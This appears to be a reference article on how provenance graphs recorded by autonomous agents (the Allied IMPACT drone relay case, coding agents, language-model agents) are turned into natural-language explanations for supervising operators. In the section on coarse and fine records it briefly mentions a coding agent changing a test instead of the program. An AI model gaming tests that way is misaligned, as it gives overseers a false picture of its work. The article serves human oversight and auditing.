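# Turning provenance graphs into natural-language explanations of what autonomous agents did

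## Provenance graphs, rhetorical structure and the operator's questions

A provenance graph records, as nodes and links, the data, processes and actors that led to a result. An autonomous agent is a software system or vehicle that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. If an agent leaves a provenance graph of its work, another program can turn that graph into sentences for the operator, the person who supervises the agent and can intervene. This method combines the older fields of provenance research, which supplies the record, and text generation, the branch of computational linguistics in which programs write prose from data.

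The main published example comes from Allied IMPACT (AIM), a military command system built by an international defence research team. Wark, Nowina-Krowicki, Lucero and colleagues (2018), in *But Why? Generating Narratives Using Provenance*, present it as a demonstration that one operator could supervise more than a dozen unmanned vehicles of different kinds. In one episode that the developers published, a surveillance drone shadowing a suspected hostile craft began to move out of communications range. A policy-checking component detected that the drone would soon break the range limit and raised an alert. In response, a plan monitor requested a communications relay. A task manager then called an automated "play", a ready-made procedure for such situations, and the system took another vehicle off a background job to serve as the relay.

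The operator ordered none of this. Someone watching the second vehicle would have seen it abandon its job with no instruction from anyone.

### What the operator needs to know

If an operator asks why the vehicle moved, the answer "to relay communications" only helps if they already know about the drone, the craft it was following and the range limit. Wark and colleagues point out that in older arrangements a whole team controlled a single vehicle remotely. One person with a dozen vehicles has to switch between situations, and in a system like AIM a change to a single piece of information can alter the displayed picture, the constraints on the vehicles, the available tasking options and the expected outcome of each. So the operator often needs to be told the situation as well as the reason for the move.

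*Demand-Driven Transparency For Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe, Miller and colleagues, 2018) offers a useful way to sort the operator's questions. It separates the input as the agent perceived it, the immediate inferences the agent drew from that input, and the agent's predictions about future events, including how uncertain those are. For the relay, the input is the drone's position and the inference is that the drone is about to lose contact. The predictions would include how long the relay will hold and what happens to the job the second vehicle dropped.

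The operator may also want to know whether to let the action stand. How urgent this is depends on whether the system has already acted, as it had in the relay case. In another AIM case, an update to an intelligence report led the system to suggest that the operator reassess an aircraft's tasking, and the operator had not yet decided when the explanation arrived.

### The PROV standard

AIM kept its record in PROV, the provenance standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV was meant for the web rather than for drones. In the worked example in W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart and traces the chart to the government dataset behind it and the man who compiled it.

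W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), the specification of the PROV data model, defines three types of node. An **entity** is a thing of any sort, such as a file, a car or an idea, that has some fixed aspects. If someone drives a car from Boston to Cambridge, "car in Boston" and "car in Cambridge" can be two entities, each with a fixed location, and the drive turns one into the other. Likewise, a vehicle's tasking before an order and its tasking afterwards are two entities, not one entity that changed. An **activity** is a process that takes time and uses, changes or produces entities. A **PROV agent** bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or what another PROV agent does. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

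W3C calls this last type an "agent", which can be confused with an autonomous agent. The two categories only partly overlap. In the relay case, both vehicles are autonomous agents, but the PROV agents below are the three software components in the command system that were responsible for the decision.

Five relations do most of the work:

- **used** links an activity to an entity it drew on.
- **wasGeneratedBy** links an entity to the activity that produced it.
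- **wasAssociatedWith** links an activity to a PROV agent that had a role in it.
- **wasAttributedTo** links an entity directly to a PROV agent.
- **wasDerivedFrom** links an entity to an earlier entity that it came from.

Each of these links points back in time, from a thing to something it depended on. The relation names are also in the past tense, because PROV describes what happened and has no relation for what may or will happen. A prediction can still enter the graph if some component wrote it down. In the relay case, for example, the alert reported a range violation that had not yet occurred. The graph then records that the policy checker made the forecast, which doesn't mean the forecast was right.

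### The relay case as a graph

The graph below is reconstructed from the developers' prose description of the relay episode. It was not exported from AIM, whose recorder built its graphs by listening to the messages that components exchanged. The developers named the components and described what each one did, but they did not list the data that the policy checker read. The track report (where the drone was and where it was heading) and the range policy are therefore inferred from the kind of check involved. The graph also treats the call to the play and the re-tasking that followed as a single activity.

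The five entities are the track report (e1), the range policy (e2), the alert (e3), the relay request (e4) and the new tasking (e5). The three activities are the policy check (a1), plan monitoring (a2) and the play call (a3). Each activity has one PROV agent. Ten relations connect them, written here in a slightly simplified form of W3C's notation, which puts the later or dependent item first in the brackets.

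| No. | Relation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | used(a1, e1) | The policy check used the track report. |
| 2 | used(a1, e2) | The policy check used the range policy. |
| 3 | wasGeneratedBy(e3, a1) | The policy check produced the alert. |
| 4 | used(a2, e3) | Plan monitoring used the alert. |
| 5 | wasGeneratedBy(e4, a2) | Plan monitoring produced the relay request. |
| 6 | used(a3, e4) | The play call used the relay request. |
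| 7 | wasGeneratedBy(e5, a3) | The play call produced the new tasking. |
| 8 | wasAssociatedWith(a1, policy checker) | The policy checker had responsibility for the policy check. |
| 9 | wasAssociatedWith(a2, plan monitor) | The plan monitor had responsibility for plan monitoring. |
| 10 | wasAssociatedWith(a3, task manager) | The task manager had responsibility for the play call. |

To find out why the second vehicle moved, a program starts at the new tasking, e5, and follows the links to a3, e4, a2, e3, a1, and finally e1 and e2. Following the links in the opposite direction shows what a change would affect. Starting from the range policy, a program would reach the alert, the request and the re-tasking, and in a fuller graph every other decision that depended on that policy.

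The table contains no attributions. W3C describes attribution as shorthand for responsibility for the activity that generated the entity, so "the alert wasAttributedTo the policy checker" would repeat the information in relations 3 and 8.

Without a wasDerivedFrom link, relations 1 and 3 do not establish that the alert came from the track report. Under the W3C specification, derivation requires a chain of usage and generation, but the used entity must also have had some influence on the new one. The specification gives the example of a painter who mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting activity used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. If the policy checker had read forty track reports in one pass, for forty different vehicles and contacts, the graph would have forty identical "used" links from the check, and only a derivation link could single out the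 report about the drone. PROV does not specify how to determine whether such a link holds, so the recorder's designer has to decide.

Recorded times can at least rule out some causes. W3C defines usage as the moment an activity begins to use an entity, before which the entity could not have affected the activity. It defines generation as the moment a new entity is completely produced. If the policy check's logged use of a track report began after the alert was complete, that report could not have prompted the alert.

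### Nucleus and satellite

Reading out the ten relations in order would give an accurate but poor explanation, because nothing in them marks the re-tasking as the main point or the range policy as support for it. To add this structure, AIM's developers used Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which describes a text by the role each part plays in relation to another.

RST began as a tool for text generation. Mann, in *Discourse Structures for Text Generation*, argued that a program that writes several connected sentences needs a theory of what makes texts coherent, and found no existing theory adequate. In RST, one part of a passage, the nucleus, is central, and other parts, the satellites, support it. Mann, Matthiessen and Thompson (1989), in *Rhetorical Structure Theory and Text Analysis*, illustrate this with two sentences from a letter to a computer magazine about a tax program. The nucleus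 is "The program as published for calendar year 1980 really works." In the satellite, the writer says they entered a year's tax figures in a few minutes and "got a result which agreed with my hand calculations to the penny."

Deletion can distinguish a nucleus from a satellite. *Neural Generative Rhetorical Structure Parsing* (2019) gives the standard criterion that a text becomes incoherent without its nucleus but not without a satellite. Without the hand calculations, the letter still makes its point, but less convincingly.

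The relation between these two sentences is "evidence", and its definition is unlike anything in PROV. It applies when the reader might not believe the nucleus enough to satisfy the writer, the reader believes the satellite or will find it credible, and taking in the satellite increases the reader's belief in the nucleus. That increase is the effect the writer intends. The conditions all concern the reader's beliefs rather than software or tax, and none requires that one event caused another. Mann and colleagues define all their relations by the writer's intended effect, although for some relations that effect is for the reader to recognise how things stand in the subject matter. One of these is "circumstance", whose satellite gives the setting in which the reader is to interpret the nucleus. An operator switching from one vehicle to another needs something close to this.

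PROV links and rhetorical relations therefore carry different information, and a program cannot derive one directly from the other. Relation 2 in the table records that the policy check used the range policy, but not whether an explanation should mention the policy to set the scene, to make the alert believable, or not at all because this operator wrote it. Mann and colleagues acknowledge that a human analyst who labels a text makes plausible, not certain, judgements about what the writer wanted. The designer of an explanation generator has to make the same kind of judgement in advance, for unseen readers and situations. AIM's developers kept the problem manageable by using only five relations.

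Nuclei and satellites can consist of smaller nuclei and satellites, so a whole text forms a hierarchy called the rhetorical tree. Mann observed that following the nuclei down through the levels leads to a single clause that represents the entire text. Satellites are optional, which makes RST attractive for a busy operator. A program can shorten an explanation by removing satellites, and the remaining text should still be coherent.

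*eRST* (2024), a proposal to extend RST, notes that the theory now covers more languages and datasets than any rival account of discourse relations, including 12 of the 26 datasets in a recent shared evaluation. It also shows that RST's trees are too strict, because a single clause can contain two connecting words that signal two different relations, and a tree can represent only one of them. Provenance graphs pose a similar problem because they need not be trees. One range policy may feed many checks, and two chains of events may meet in one decision. A program that turns such a graph into a tree has to drop some links or mention some nodes twice.

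### From content to wording

Programs that generate text were serving as explanation tools for non-experts in software engineering and medicine well before AIM, as Reiter reported in *Building Natural Language Generation Systems*. They usually work in stages. In the common design that the *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) describes, a text planner selects the content and structures it. A sentence planner then decides what to combine into one sentence, which words to use and how to refer to things, and a realiser produces the finished text. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (2024) groups much the same tasks under two questions, "What to say?" and "How to say it?"

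Three stages are enough here: choosing content, structuring it and wording it. In the relay case, choosing content means deciding which of the ten relations to tell the operator about. The plan monitor could perhaps be left out, since it only passed the problem along. Structuring means making the re-tasking the nucleus and the drone's approaching loss of contact its satellite. Wording means producing a sentence such as "Another vehicle is now relaying communications because the surveillance drone was about to go out of range."

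Poor selection leaves out something the operator needed. Poor structuring can put a "because" between two events when the record shows only that one came after the other. Poor wording can leave it unclear which of the two vehicles "it" refers to. The stages also overlap. The *Survey* gives the example of referring expressions, where the system may have to build parts of the sentence before choosing between a name and a pronoun.

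Systems that start from raw numbers must first pick out trends in the data and interpret them. In AIM, the policy checker did some of this interpretation before the explanation generator started, by turning positions into an "impending violation". An explanation that starts from the alert therefore relies on the checker's interpretation, whether or not it is correct.

### Explanation and justification

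"Why did that vehicle move?" can be a request for an explanation of how the action came about or for a justification of why it was acceptable. People blur the two in ordinary talk, and so do system designers. The organisers of *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), the workshop where Wark and colleagues presented their system, wrote that AI decisions would need to be justified on grounds of ethics and trust, then offered systems that explain their actions as a potential remedy. Mann anticipated the stronger demand, for justification, decades earlier. In a footnote to his paper, he predicted that AI systems would have to show that their conclusions were acceptable by arguing for them in English.

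An explanation can draw on the ten relations, which show that a check led to an alert, the alert to a request, and the request to a new tasking. Justifying the re-tasking would require showing that keeping contact with the drone was worth more than the job the second vehicle gave up, and that relaying was better than calling the drone back or accepting a gap in contact. The graph has no nodes for the abandoned job or the alternatives.

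The explanation could also be correct in every link even though the re-tasking was unnecessary, for example if the track report was ten minutes old and the drone had since turned back.

The range policy (e2) is the only part of the graph that bears on both explanation and justification. It helps explain what happened because it is an input to the policy check, and it bears on justification because it is a rule that somebody thought the vehicles should follow. W3C lists checking that a process complied with given requirements among the uses of provenance, and an operator could use the graph in that way. But this supports only a narrow justification, that the system acted to keep within a rule. It does not show whether the rule was a good one for a drone that was shadowing a suspect.

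The developers write that the plan monitor requested a relay to preserve the drone's current tasking, and that the play was meant to satisfy the policy by avoiding the violation. The ten relations don't record these purposes, because "used", "wasGeneratedBy" and "wasAssociatedWith" can't express them. PROV can record purposes in a plan, which W3C defines as an entity that represents steps one or more PROV agents intended as a way to achieve some goals. A recorder can attach a plan to the link between an activity and its PROV agent, and W3C mentions providing explanations as one reason to do so. If AIM's recorder attached the play to relation 10 as a plan, with its goal written out, a generator could report what the play was for, though the operator would still have to judge whether that goal justified using a vehicle.

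## Recording an autonomous agent's decisions as a graph

Allied IMPACT's developers recorded the messages sent between components instead of making each component, such as the policy checker, log its own inputs and conclusions. In IMPACT, the prototype that Allied IMPACT extended, all messages between components passed through a central hub, and each component subscribed to the kinds it needed. The developers added a provenance service that received every message, picked out the ones of interest and converted them to PROV while the system ran. Nowina-Krowicki, Argent and colleagues describe the same arrangement for Allied IMPACT in *Managing Provenance using Multimedia Narrative* (2018), where the recorder built its graph with an open-source Python library.

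This design requires no changes to the components, which helps when teams in several countries have written them. It also makes the recorder a grey-box method, because it has access to the messages that pass between components but not to what happens inside them.

The policy check is an example of that limit. The policy checker was a separate program called COMPACT, which exchanged messages with the hub through a bridge. A recorder on the hub can log the vehicles' position reports and COMPACT's alert, but it cannot log COMPACT reading a particular report or projecting the drone's path. The link from the alert to the policy check is therefore based on a recorded message, while the link from the policy check to the track report is based on the designer's knowledge of how COMPACT works, unless the alert names the report it was based on.

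### Provenance templates

A programmer who uses a PROV library has to write code for every node and link. Moreau, Batlajery and colleagues, in *A Templating System to Generate Provenance*, cite a standard test graph that took 200 lines of Java, 130 of them for the links. Each link repeats the names of the nodes at its ends and has to point the right way, so there are many chances for error.

Their alternative is the provenance template, a graph pattern with blanks that a running system fills with logged values. A template for the policy check, activity a1 in the relay graph, could contain these five links. The prefix "var:" marks a blank.

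| Template | After filling |
|---|---|
| used(var:check, var:report) | used(a1, e1) |
| used(var:check, var:policy) | used(a1, e2) |
| wasGeneratedBy(var:alert, var:check) | wasGeneratedBy(e3, a1) |
| wasAssociatedWith(var:check, var:checker) | wasAssociatedWith(a1, policy checker) |
| wasDerivedFrom(var:alert, var:report) | wasDerivedFrom(e3, e1) |

When the alert arrives, a recorder that uses this template only has to list a value for each blank, such as a1 for "check" and the track report e1 for "report". Moreau and colleagues call this list a set of bindings. A separate program combines the bindings with the template to produce the graph. The first four rows reproduce relations 1, 2, 3 and 8 of the relay graph, and the fifth adds the derivation link that the relay graph lacked.

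The fifth row can produce false links, because when a blank has several values, the program by default creates a link for every combination. Suppose the policy checker read forty track reports in one pass and raised two alerts, each caused by a single report. The fifth row would then produce eighty derivation links, seventy-eight of them false. A designer can pair the values of two blanks in order, but only if both blanks have the same number of values. In the forty-report case, it would be better to give the derivation its own template and fill it once per alert. The recorder would still need data on which report caused which alert, which a template can't supply.

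If a blank has no value, what the program does depends on its mode. In strict mode, which Moreau and colleagues find useful for debugging, it stops with an error. In the mode they would use in a deployed application, it leaves out whatever it cannot complete. In that mode, if the alert message didn't identify the range policy, the second row would be missing from the graph, and a reader would have to compare the graph with the template to notice.

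Templates also let someone who knows PROV design the pattern, while the programmers of each component only log values. The designer can later add a link between existing blanks without anyone changing the components.

Moreau and colleagues measured the time and storage that templates need, using 6,893 sets of bindings from four applications, among them a car-pooling service and a system for tracking school food. Filling a template took 0.23 milliseconds on average, excluding the time to read the templates from storage and write the results back. That would allow more than 4,000 fillings a second on one processor core. The bindings took up about 40% as much space as the finished graphs, so a system could store only the bindings and build the graph when somebody asks for an explanation. None of the four applications was a command system, but at this speed filling templates is unlikely to be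 a bottleneck in one.

### Recording authority

The relay graph shows which data led to the re-tasking, but not why the system acted without asking the operator first. In IMPACT, that depended on the "working agreement", rules in which the operator specified what the automation could decide by itself.

When COMPACT predicted that an aircraft would enter a restricted zone, it published an alert. The plan monitor then requested a new task, and the task manager created a job to reroute the aircraft and notified the operator. If the operator had earlier set the working agreement to let the automation reroute aircraft, the task manager carried out the job at once; otherwise, the system waited for a person.

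PROV can record this. In the relay case, the working agreement could become a sixth entity, e6, with two links: used(a3, e6), because the play call consulted it, and wasAttributedTo(e6, operator), because the operator set it. PROV's "actedOnBehalfOf" relation passes responsibility from one PROV agent to another, so the graph could also record that the task manager acted on the operator's behalf. An explanation could then include the sentence "The task manager did this without asking because you allowed it to call relay plays."

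Operators can change a working agreement during a mission. Each version should therefore be a separate entity, and the play call should link to the version in force when the call was made. Otherwise, an operator who withdrew the permission at noon might read that the 11:40 re-tasking broke the rules. A recorder on the hub can make this link only if the settings pass through the hub as messages or the designer supplies them some other way.

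The range policy also has authority, but it restricts where a vehicle may go, whereas the working agreement determines who may decide how to respond to a breach.

When an operator called a play by hand, the software offered several solutions, with its top-rated one first, and the operator could choose any of them. The developers' example graph attributes the resulting mission to both the operator and the aircraft, and derives it from the set of solutions. This graph therefore includes the alternatives, which the relay graph does not.

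People can also authorize an agent's actions in a system that the recorder doesn't cover. IMPACT could fly real vehicles through a separate control-station framework, where a person had to approve every mission IMPACT planned. A record that ended at the play call would omit that approval.

### A planner that records its own dependencies

Exposing the internals of the component that makes the decision removes the grey-box limit. Friedman, Goldman and colleagues (2020), in *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context*, did this with Shop3, a planner that breaks a task into smaller tasks until it reaches actions a vehicle can perform directly. For each task, it chooses a "method", a recipe for breaking the task down, and it backtracks if the pieces conflict.

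The extended Shop3 records its dependencies as it plans. It links each choice to the method or action definition that justified it, and each precondition to the earlier action that made it true or the source that reported it. Some preconditions can only be inferred logically from other facts, so the team extended the planner's built-in theorem prover to record those inferences too. A hub recorder could at best log the finished plan. Friedman and colleagues say the tracking does not make the planner less efficient.

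They then convert the result to PROV. Planned tasks become activities, the vehicles that will perform them become PROV agents, and the planner's beliefs and information sources become entities. This uses PROV to describe plans, although the standard is meant for past events. A generator that treated every activity as completed could report to an operator that a rover "took an image" when it had only planned to, so the graph needs to label each activity as planned or completed.

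### Assumptions, appraisals and confidence

PROV can record that a policy check used a track report, but it has no standard way to record that somebody doubted the report. A vocabulary called DIVE (Dynamic Information Validation and Explanation), which Friedman, Rye and colleagues (2020), in *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis*, designed as an extension of PROV, adds four kinds of judgement:

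- An **appraisal** rates one item, for example a low-confidence rating for a track report.
- **Evidence** marks one entity as counting for or against another.
- A **preference** ranks one item above another, other things being equal.
- A **nexus** rates how well a set of entities fit together.

Every judgement belongs to the person or program that made it, and two of them may disagree about the same item.

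Software can then carry the ratings through the graph. In the Shop3 demonstration, two vehicles could each obtain an image of the same target. The rover's part of the plan relied on a terrain map with a confidence of 0.20, while an elevation map had 0.80. A step that needs all of its inputs takes the lowest confidence among them, so the rover's part received the low score. A result that can be reached in either of two ways takes the higher score, so the terrain map did not lower the confidence of the goal as a whole. These simple rules do not raise confidence when two independent sources agree. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this in the DIVE paper and suggest Bayesian methods as an alternative.

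DIVE's software also works out which sets of assumptions would be enough to support each conclusion. A user can switch off a source and see which conclusions still have support. In a fictional exercise, three lines of evidence placed a cargo ship in the United States: its own radio transponder, a shipping news item and a social media post. Switching off self-reported data excluded the transponder evidence, but the other two lines still supported the conclusion. When the user also switched off the program that picks out names in text, the conclusion lost its remaining support, because the news item and the post, which had looked like separate sources, both depended on that program.

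Friedman and colleagues assume that every software agent logs its provenance soundly, completely and at the right level of detail. They warn that the confidence scores could otherwise mislead, and propose allowing an agent into the system only if its logging meets this standard.

### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model usually works in a loop. A surrounding program sends the model a prompt, and the model returns text. If the text asks for a tool, such as a file search, the program runs the tool and puts the result into the next prompt. PROV's definitions suggest how to record such a run:

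| Part of the run | PROV node |
|---|---|
| Prompt, response, tool result, message to another agent, version of a file | Entity |
| Call to the model, run of a tool, a person's review of a request | Activity |
| Language-model agent, user, person who approves requests | PROV agent |
| Approval or refusal | Entity, generated by the review and attributed to whoever decided |

A "tool call" becomes two nodes in the graph. The model's request is text, so it is an entity, while the tool's run is an activity. If a person refuses the request or a policy blocks it, the graph contains the request but no run. Any chain of thought the model writes before acting can be recorded as another entity, which shows that the model produced it but leaves open whether it gives the real reason for the action.

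In this setting, the surrounding program assembles the prompt, so it can log exactly what the model received. This is an advantage over Allied IMPACT, where a hub recorder has to infer what COMPACT read. The forty-report problem still applies, because if a prompt contains forty documents, the model call used all of them and the log does not show which ones affected the response.

*PROV-AGENT* (2025), by Souza and colleagues, addresses scientific workflows in which several agents pass results to one another, so one agent's mistake can become the next one's input. Existing methods did not connect agents' prompts, responses and decisions with the rest of the workflow. The system extends PROV and captures agents' interactions in near real time, partly through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Its developers evaluated it on workflows that ran across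 small local devices, cloud services and supercomputers.

According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, PROV's three node types fit agent runs well, and relations such as "use", "generate" and "derive" carry over unchanged. Others, including "trigger" and "invalidate", need a stronger meaning than PROV gives them. PROV does not directly express "support" and "contradict", because these depend on comparing the content of two items. For example, a graph can record that an agent read a test report before writing "all tests pass", but a person or program has to read both to find that the report lists a failure. DIVE's earlier evidence links expressed similar relations. They also identify who made the judgement, which matters because the judge may well be another language model.

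*LLMography* (2026) lists other things that PROV leaves the designer to represent, including corrections, rejected alternatives and human validation. An operator who wants to know whether an action was justified, as well as what led to it, will often need this information.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that links a model call to the tool it invoked, the low-level system operations that followed, any decision by a person, and the audit record. A separate log holds what went into the model's context. The system also checks each record against a list of required parts and reports any that are missing, so gaps don't go unnoticed as they can with an incomplete template. Its developers say the links show how records connect but do not establish that one event caused another.

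*Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems* (Aryan and Ekaputra) gives a more complete example, a small coding agent that repairs failing tests. Each action in its graph has a tool, a start time and a status such as "completed" or "blocked". In the sample trace, the agent runs the tests, and 75 seconds later a policy against network commands blocks a shell command. The graph stores the policy's identifier and the reason for the refusal. It can also record which risky actions needed approval and who gave it, much as a working agreement would in Allied IMPACT.

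The schema links each action to the one before it with "wasInformedBy", which in PROV means that the later activity used something the earlier one produced. In the sample trace, the blocked command came after the test run, but nothing shows that it used the test results. A generator that took the link literally could write "because the tests failed, the agent tried a network command" when the record only supports "after the tests, the agent tried a network command." The schema also links edited files to actions through "used", and without a "wasGeneratedBy" link to the new version, a program cannot tell an edit from a read.

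Aryan and Ekaputra ran the agent fifteen times on one repair task. The median run took between 4.2 and 5.5 seconds, depending on the retry settings, and the largest graph file they list was 157 kilobytes. They timed the agent only with recording switched on, so these figures don't show how much time recording added. As a rough comparison, filling fifty templates at Moreau and colleagues' average speed would take about 12 milliseconds, or 0.3% of the shortest median run. Storing long prompts and tool results would add to that time.

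### Coarse and fine records

A designer also has to decide how much each activity covers. The relay episode could go into the graph at three levels of detail:

| Level | Activities | Relations | What an explanation could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 1 | 4 | The system re-tasked a vehicle, using a track report and the range policy. |
| As in the relay graph | 3 | 10 | The policy checker raised an alert, the plan monitor requested a relay and the task manager called a play. |
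| Fine | 4 | 13 | In addition, the policy checker predicted the drone's position and compared the prediction with the range limit. |

The coarse version treats the whole episode as one activity of the command system, so an operator who thinks the relay was a mistake could not learn from it which component to examine. The fine version splits the policy check in two and adds the predicted position as an entity. The operator could then see, for example, that the predicted position was five kilometres from where the drone went. A recorder on the hub can't produce this version if the predicted position never leaves COMPACT.

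Coarse activities can also obscure what caused each output. Suppose the single activity also covered rerouting another aircraft around a restricted zone. The range policy and the zone would both be inputs, and both new taskings would be outputs, but the graph would not show which input led to which tasking.

The same choice arises with a coding agent. A coarse record has one activity, "fix the failing test", with the old file as input and the new file as output. A fine record includes every model call and tool run, so it might show that the agent changed the test instead of the program, but it will also contain dozens of steps that operators don't want to hear about.

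Designers have chosen different levels of detail for the graph. In the four applications that Moreau and colleagues studied, a template might cover a software method, a supplier's invoice, a step in a statistical workflow or one screen of a user interface. The DIVE team represented each software agent's action as a single activity because they wanted to check what passed between agents, not how each one worked. Lange, who had worked on the Allied IMPACT recorder, lists the graph's granularity among the difficulties in learning about an autonomous agent's decisions from its provenance (*Autonomous decision provenance as a requirement for building trust*, 2022).

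A provenance graph can record both an agent's named activities and the individual values it reads and writes. *Automated Provenance Graphs for models@run.time*, by Reynolds, García-Domínguez and Bencomo, describes a recorder for programs that keep a model of their own state and consult it when they make decisions. The recorder automatically logs every read and write of that model. The developer marks which code belongs to a named activity, such as "update traffic lights", and can nest activities inside one another. The recorder then links each read or write to the activity running at the time, so an explanation can start from the named activity and go down to single values if the operator asks.

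Such logs grow quickly, so Reynolds and colleagues divide the history into periods. Each period can begin with a snapshot of the program's state, which lets a system delete old periods without damaging later ones. The developer also needs access to the code, which Allied IMPACT's designers had chosen not to rely on.

Designers still have to judge how much detail a good explanation needs. Aryan and Ekaputra planned to test how coarser logging of their agent would affect the explanations, but had not done so when they published.

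## Selecting and condensing the part of the graph to explain

The relay graph has eleven nodes, few enough for one explanation to mention them all. A day of operations could produce many thousands of nodes, and the operator may have time to hear about five. Most of the selection depends on the operator's question, which determines the node a program starts from and whether it searches what came before that node or what came after.

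### Walking back from a result

To answer "Why did the system re-task this vehicle?", a program starts at the new tasking, e5, and follows the links back in time. It then needs a rule for when to stop. All eleven nodes lie somewhere on the walk back from e5, and a fuller record would continue past the track report to the sensor readings behind it. The stopping point limits what the explanation can contain:

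| Links followed from e5 | Earliest item reached | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Relay request (e4) | The task manager called a relay play because the plan monitor requested one. |
| 4 | Alert (e3) | A surveillance drone was about to go out of communications range. |
| 6 | Track report (e1) and range policy (e2) | The drone's reported position and heading would have taken it past the limit in the range policy. |

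The two-link answer is true, but it doesn't help anyone who wonders why the plan monitor requested a relay. Four links are probably right for most operators. Someone who suspects that the drone's reported position was wrong needs all six.

A fixed limit on the number of links is unreliable, though, because the number depends on how much detail the recorder logs. If the recorder splits the policy check into a prediction and a comparison, the track report moves from six links away to eight, beyond a six-link limit. It is safer to stop at a type of node, such as the first alert, or at something the operator has already seen.

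The program also has to choose which links to follow. Where the recorder logged derivation links, the program should prefer them to "used" links, because following "used" links would lead it to every track report that the policy check read.

In the relay demonstration, the program started from the relay activity and chose its path with what *Managing Provenance using Multimedia Narrative* calls a simple heuristic. For the later intelligence-report case, Wark and colleagues had it start from a chosen entity or PROV agent and follow the links recursively. The same episode can then produce an explanation about a change of job if the program starts from the second vehicle, or about keeping contact if it starts from the drone. In both demonstrations the links came from the log, so nobody had to specify the dependencies between components in advance.

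### Walking forward from an input

To answer "What does this report change?", the program must walk the graph in the other direction. It starts from the track report, e1, and reaches the alert, the relay request and finally the new tasking. In Wark and colleagues' intelligence-report case, the same kind of walk leads from the updated report to the suggestion that the operator reassess an aircraft's tasking.

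This only works for a report the system has already processed. When a report has just arrived, no activity has used it, so the graph contains nothing after it. To warn the operator early, a program can start from the older report that the new one replaces, walk forward, and list everything that relied on the outdated information. The program can find the older report easily because PROV can mark the new one as a revision of it. For example, if a new track report shows that the drone has turned back, walking forward from the old report leads to the relay tasking, and the program can tell the operator that the relay may no longer be necessary.

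The explanation should use "may", because a forward walk finds everything that depended on an input, including results that a new value would leave unchanged. If the new report changes the drone's recorded position by only fifty metres, the policy check would raise the same alert and the relay should stay, but confirming this requires rerunning the check.

### Why-not and what-if questions

Operators also ask about things that did not happen, which are harder to find in a record of events. Aryan and Ekaputra built their coding agent on SPEAR (Semantic Process Engine for Agents over RDF) and gave it prepared queries for three kinds of question. The "why" query lists a run's actions in order, with their tools, times, outcomes and files. The "why-not" query returns every blocked action with the reason for the refusal. The "impact" query finds actions that share a file with a chosen action, to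 show what an edit may have affected.

Aryan and Ekaputra ran each kind of query fifty times. The median time was 12.7 milliseconds for "why", 30.6 for "why-not" and 12.9 for "impact", and at least 95% of each kind finished within 34 milliseconds, too quickly for a person to notice the wait. These were small graphs from one repair task, however, and they have yet to test longer runs. They also haven't measured how accurately the queries reconstruct what the agent did, which matters more than speed, but they plan to compare the answers with hand-labelled traces.

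The impact query is the weakest of the three. Its published pattern requires only that two different actions used the same file, so without a time condition it would also return actions from before the edit. Aryan and Ekaputra acknowledge that the query does not model how parts of a program depend on one another. An edit to one file can break code in another, and the query would miss this if no action in the log used both files.

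The why-not query works because the graph keeps refused actions and the reasons for refusing them, such as the ban on network commands in the sample trace. A chat agent in Allied IMPACT similarly told operators which constraints blocked a play. This can be more useful than an account of a past event. If an operator learns that a relay play failed because no free vehicle had enough fuel, they know what they would have to change.

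Neither approach can explain why the system never tried an action. The question "Why didn't you call the drone back?" has no starting node in the relay graph. The plan monitor may have compared a recall with a relay and chosen the relay, or it may have had no rule for recalling drones. A why-not query would return an empty result in both cases, and an explanation generator should not report that as "nothing prevented it". The recorder can avoid some of this ambiguity by logging the options the software evaluated, as Allied IMPACT did for plays that operators called by hand.

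For what-if questions, SPEAR only marks the actions that a program would have to replay, and Aryan and Ekaputra leave the replay itself to later work. Suppose an operator asks what would have happened if the range limit had been ten kilometres longer. A forward walk from the range policy, e2, shows that the alert, the request and the tasking need to be recomputed. To find out whether the alert would still have appeared, someone has to rerun the policy checker with the new limit and the old track report. Replay is less reliable for a language-model agent because the model may respond differently to the same prompt, so a different outcome in one replay doesn't show that the changed input caused it.

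DIVE's software can already answer one kind of what-if question without a replay, namely whether a conclusion would still hold if a source were lost.

### Explainability-by-Design

All of these queries take the log as it is. Explainability-by-Design is a method for organisations that must explain automated decisions, and it works in the opposite order. It begins with the explanation and works back to what the system has to record. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, describe the engineering in detail. The whole process has five steps:

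1. A legal or other expert writes an explanation requirement. It gives the minimum content, the audience and an example of the finished text.
2. A data engineer finds where the application holds that content and designs provenance templates that log it.
3. The engineer writes a provenance query that leads from the decision to each item in the example text.
4. The engineer turns each example sentence into an explanation plan, a grammatical tree in which some words are fixed and others are blanks for the query's results.
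5. Staff of the organisation judge the explanations that come out.

One of their two test cases was a credit decision. The query for one sentence starts at the bank's decision, follows derivation links backward, and collects every credit record it finds. This is the same backward walk as in the relay case, but the program selects nodes by type, so the number of links doesn't matter. The explanation plan puts the records into a sentence that begins "Your credit score was impacted by". The engineer also defines profiles for different readers, so the same plan produces "the borrower's" instead of "your" for bank staff.

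Some audiences need different facts as well as different pronouns. Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues (2024), in *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design*, sort explanation requirements along nine dimensions, among them what triggers the explanation, who will read it and what it should enable them to do. The minimum content determines the provenance query, while the reader and the goal guide the wording. They worked through a loan scenario in which a bank automatically approves or rejects clear cases and sends the rest to an officer. The sample texts for one rejected application differ considerably:

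| | Applicant | Bank staff |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Negative credit history | A credit score below the threshold of 750 |
| Evidence | Three late payments | Two late payments and one missed payment, with the credit report they came from |
| Alternatives | None | The score of 715 could support a loan of up to £10,000, but this fell outside the bank's 20% tolerance |
| Next step | How to request a review | Which officer reviewed the decision |

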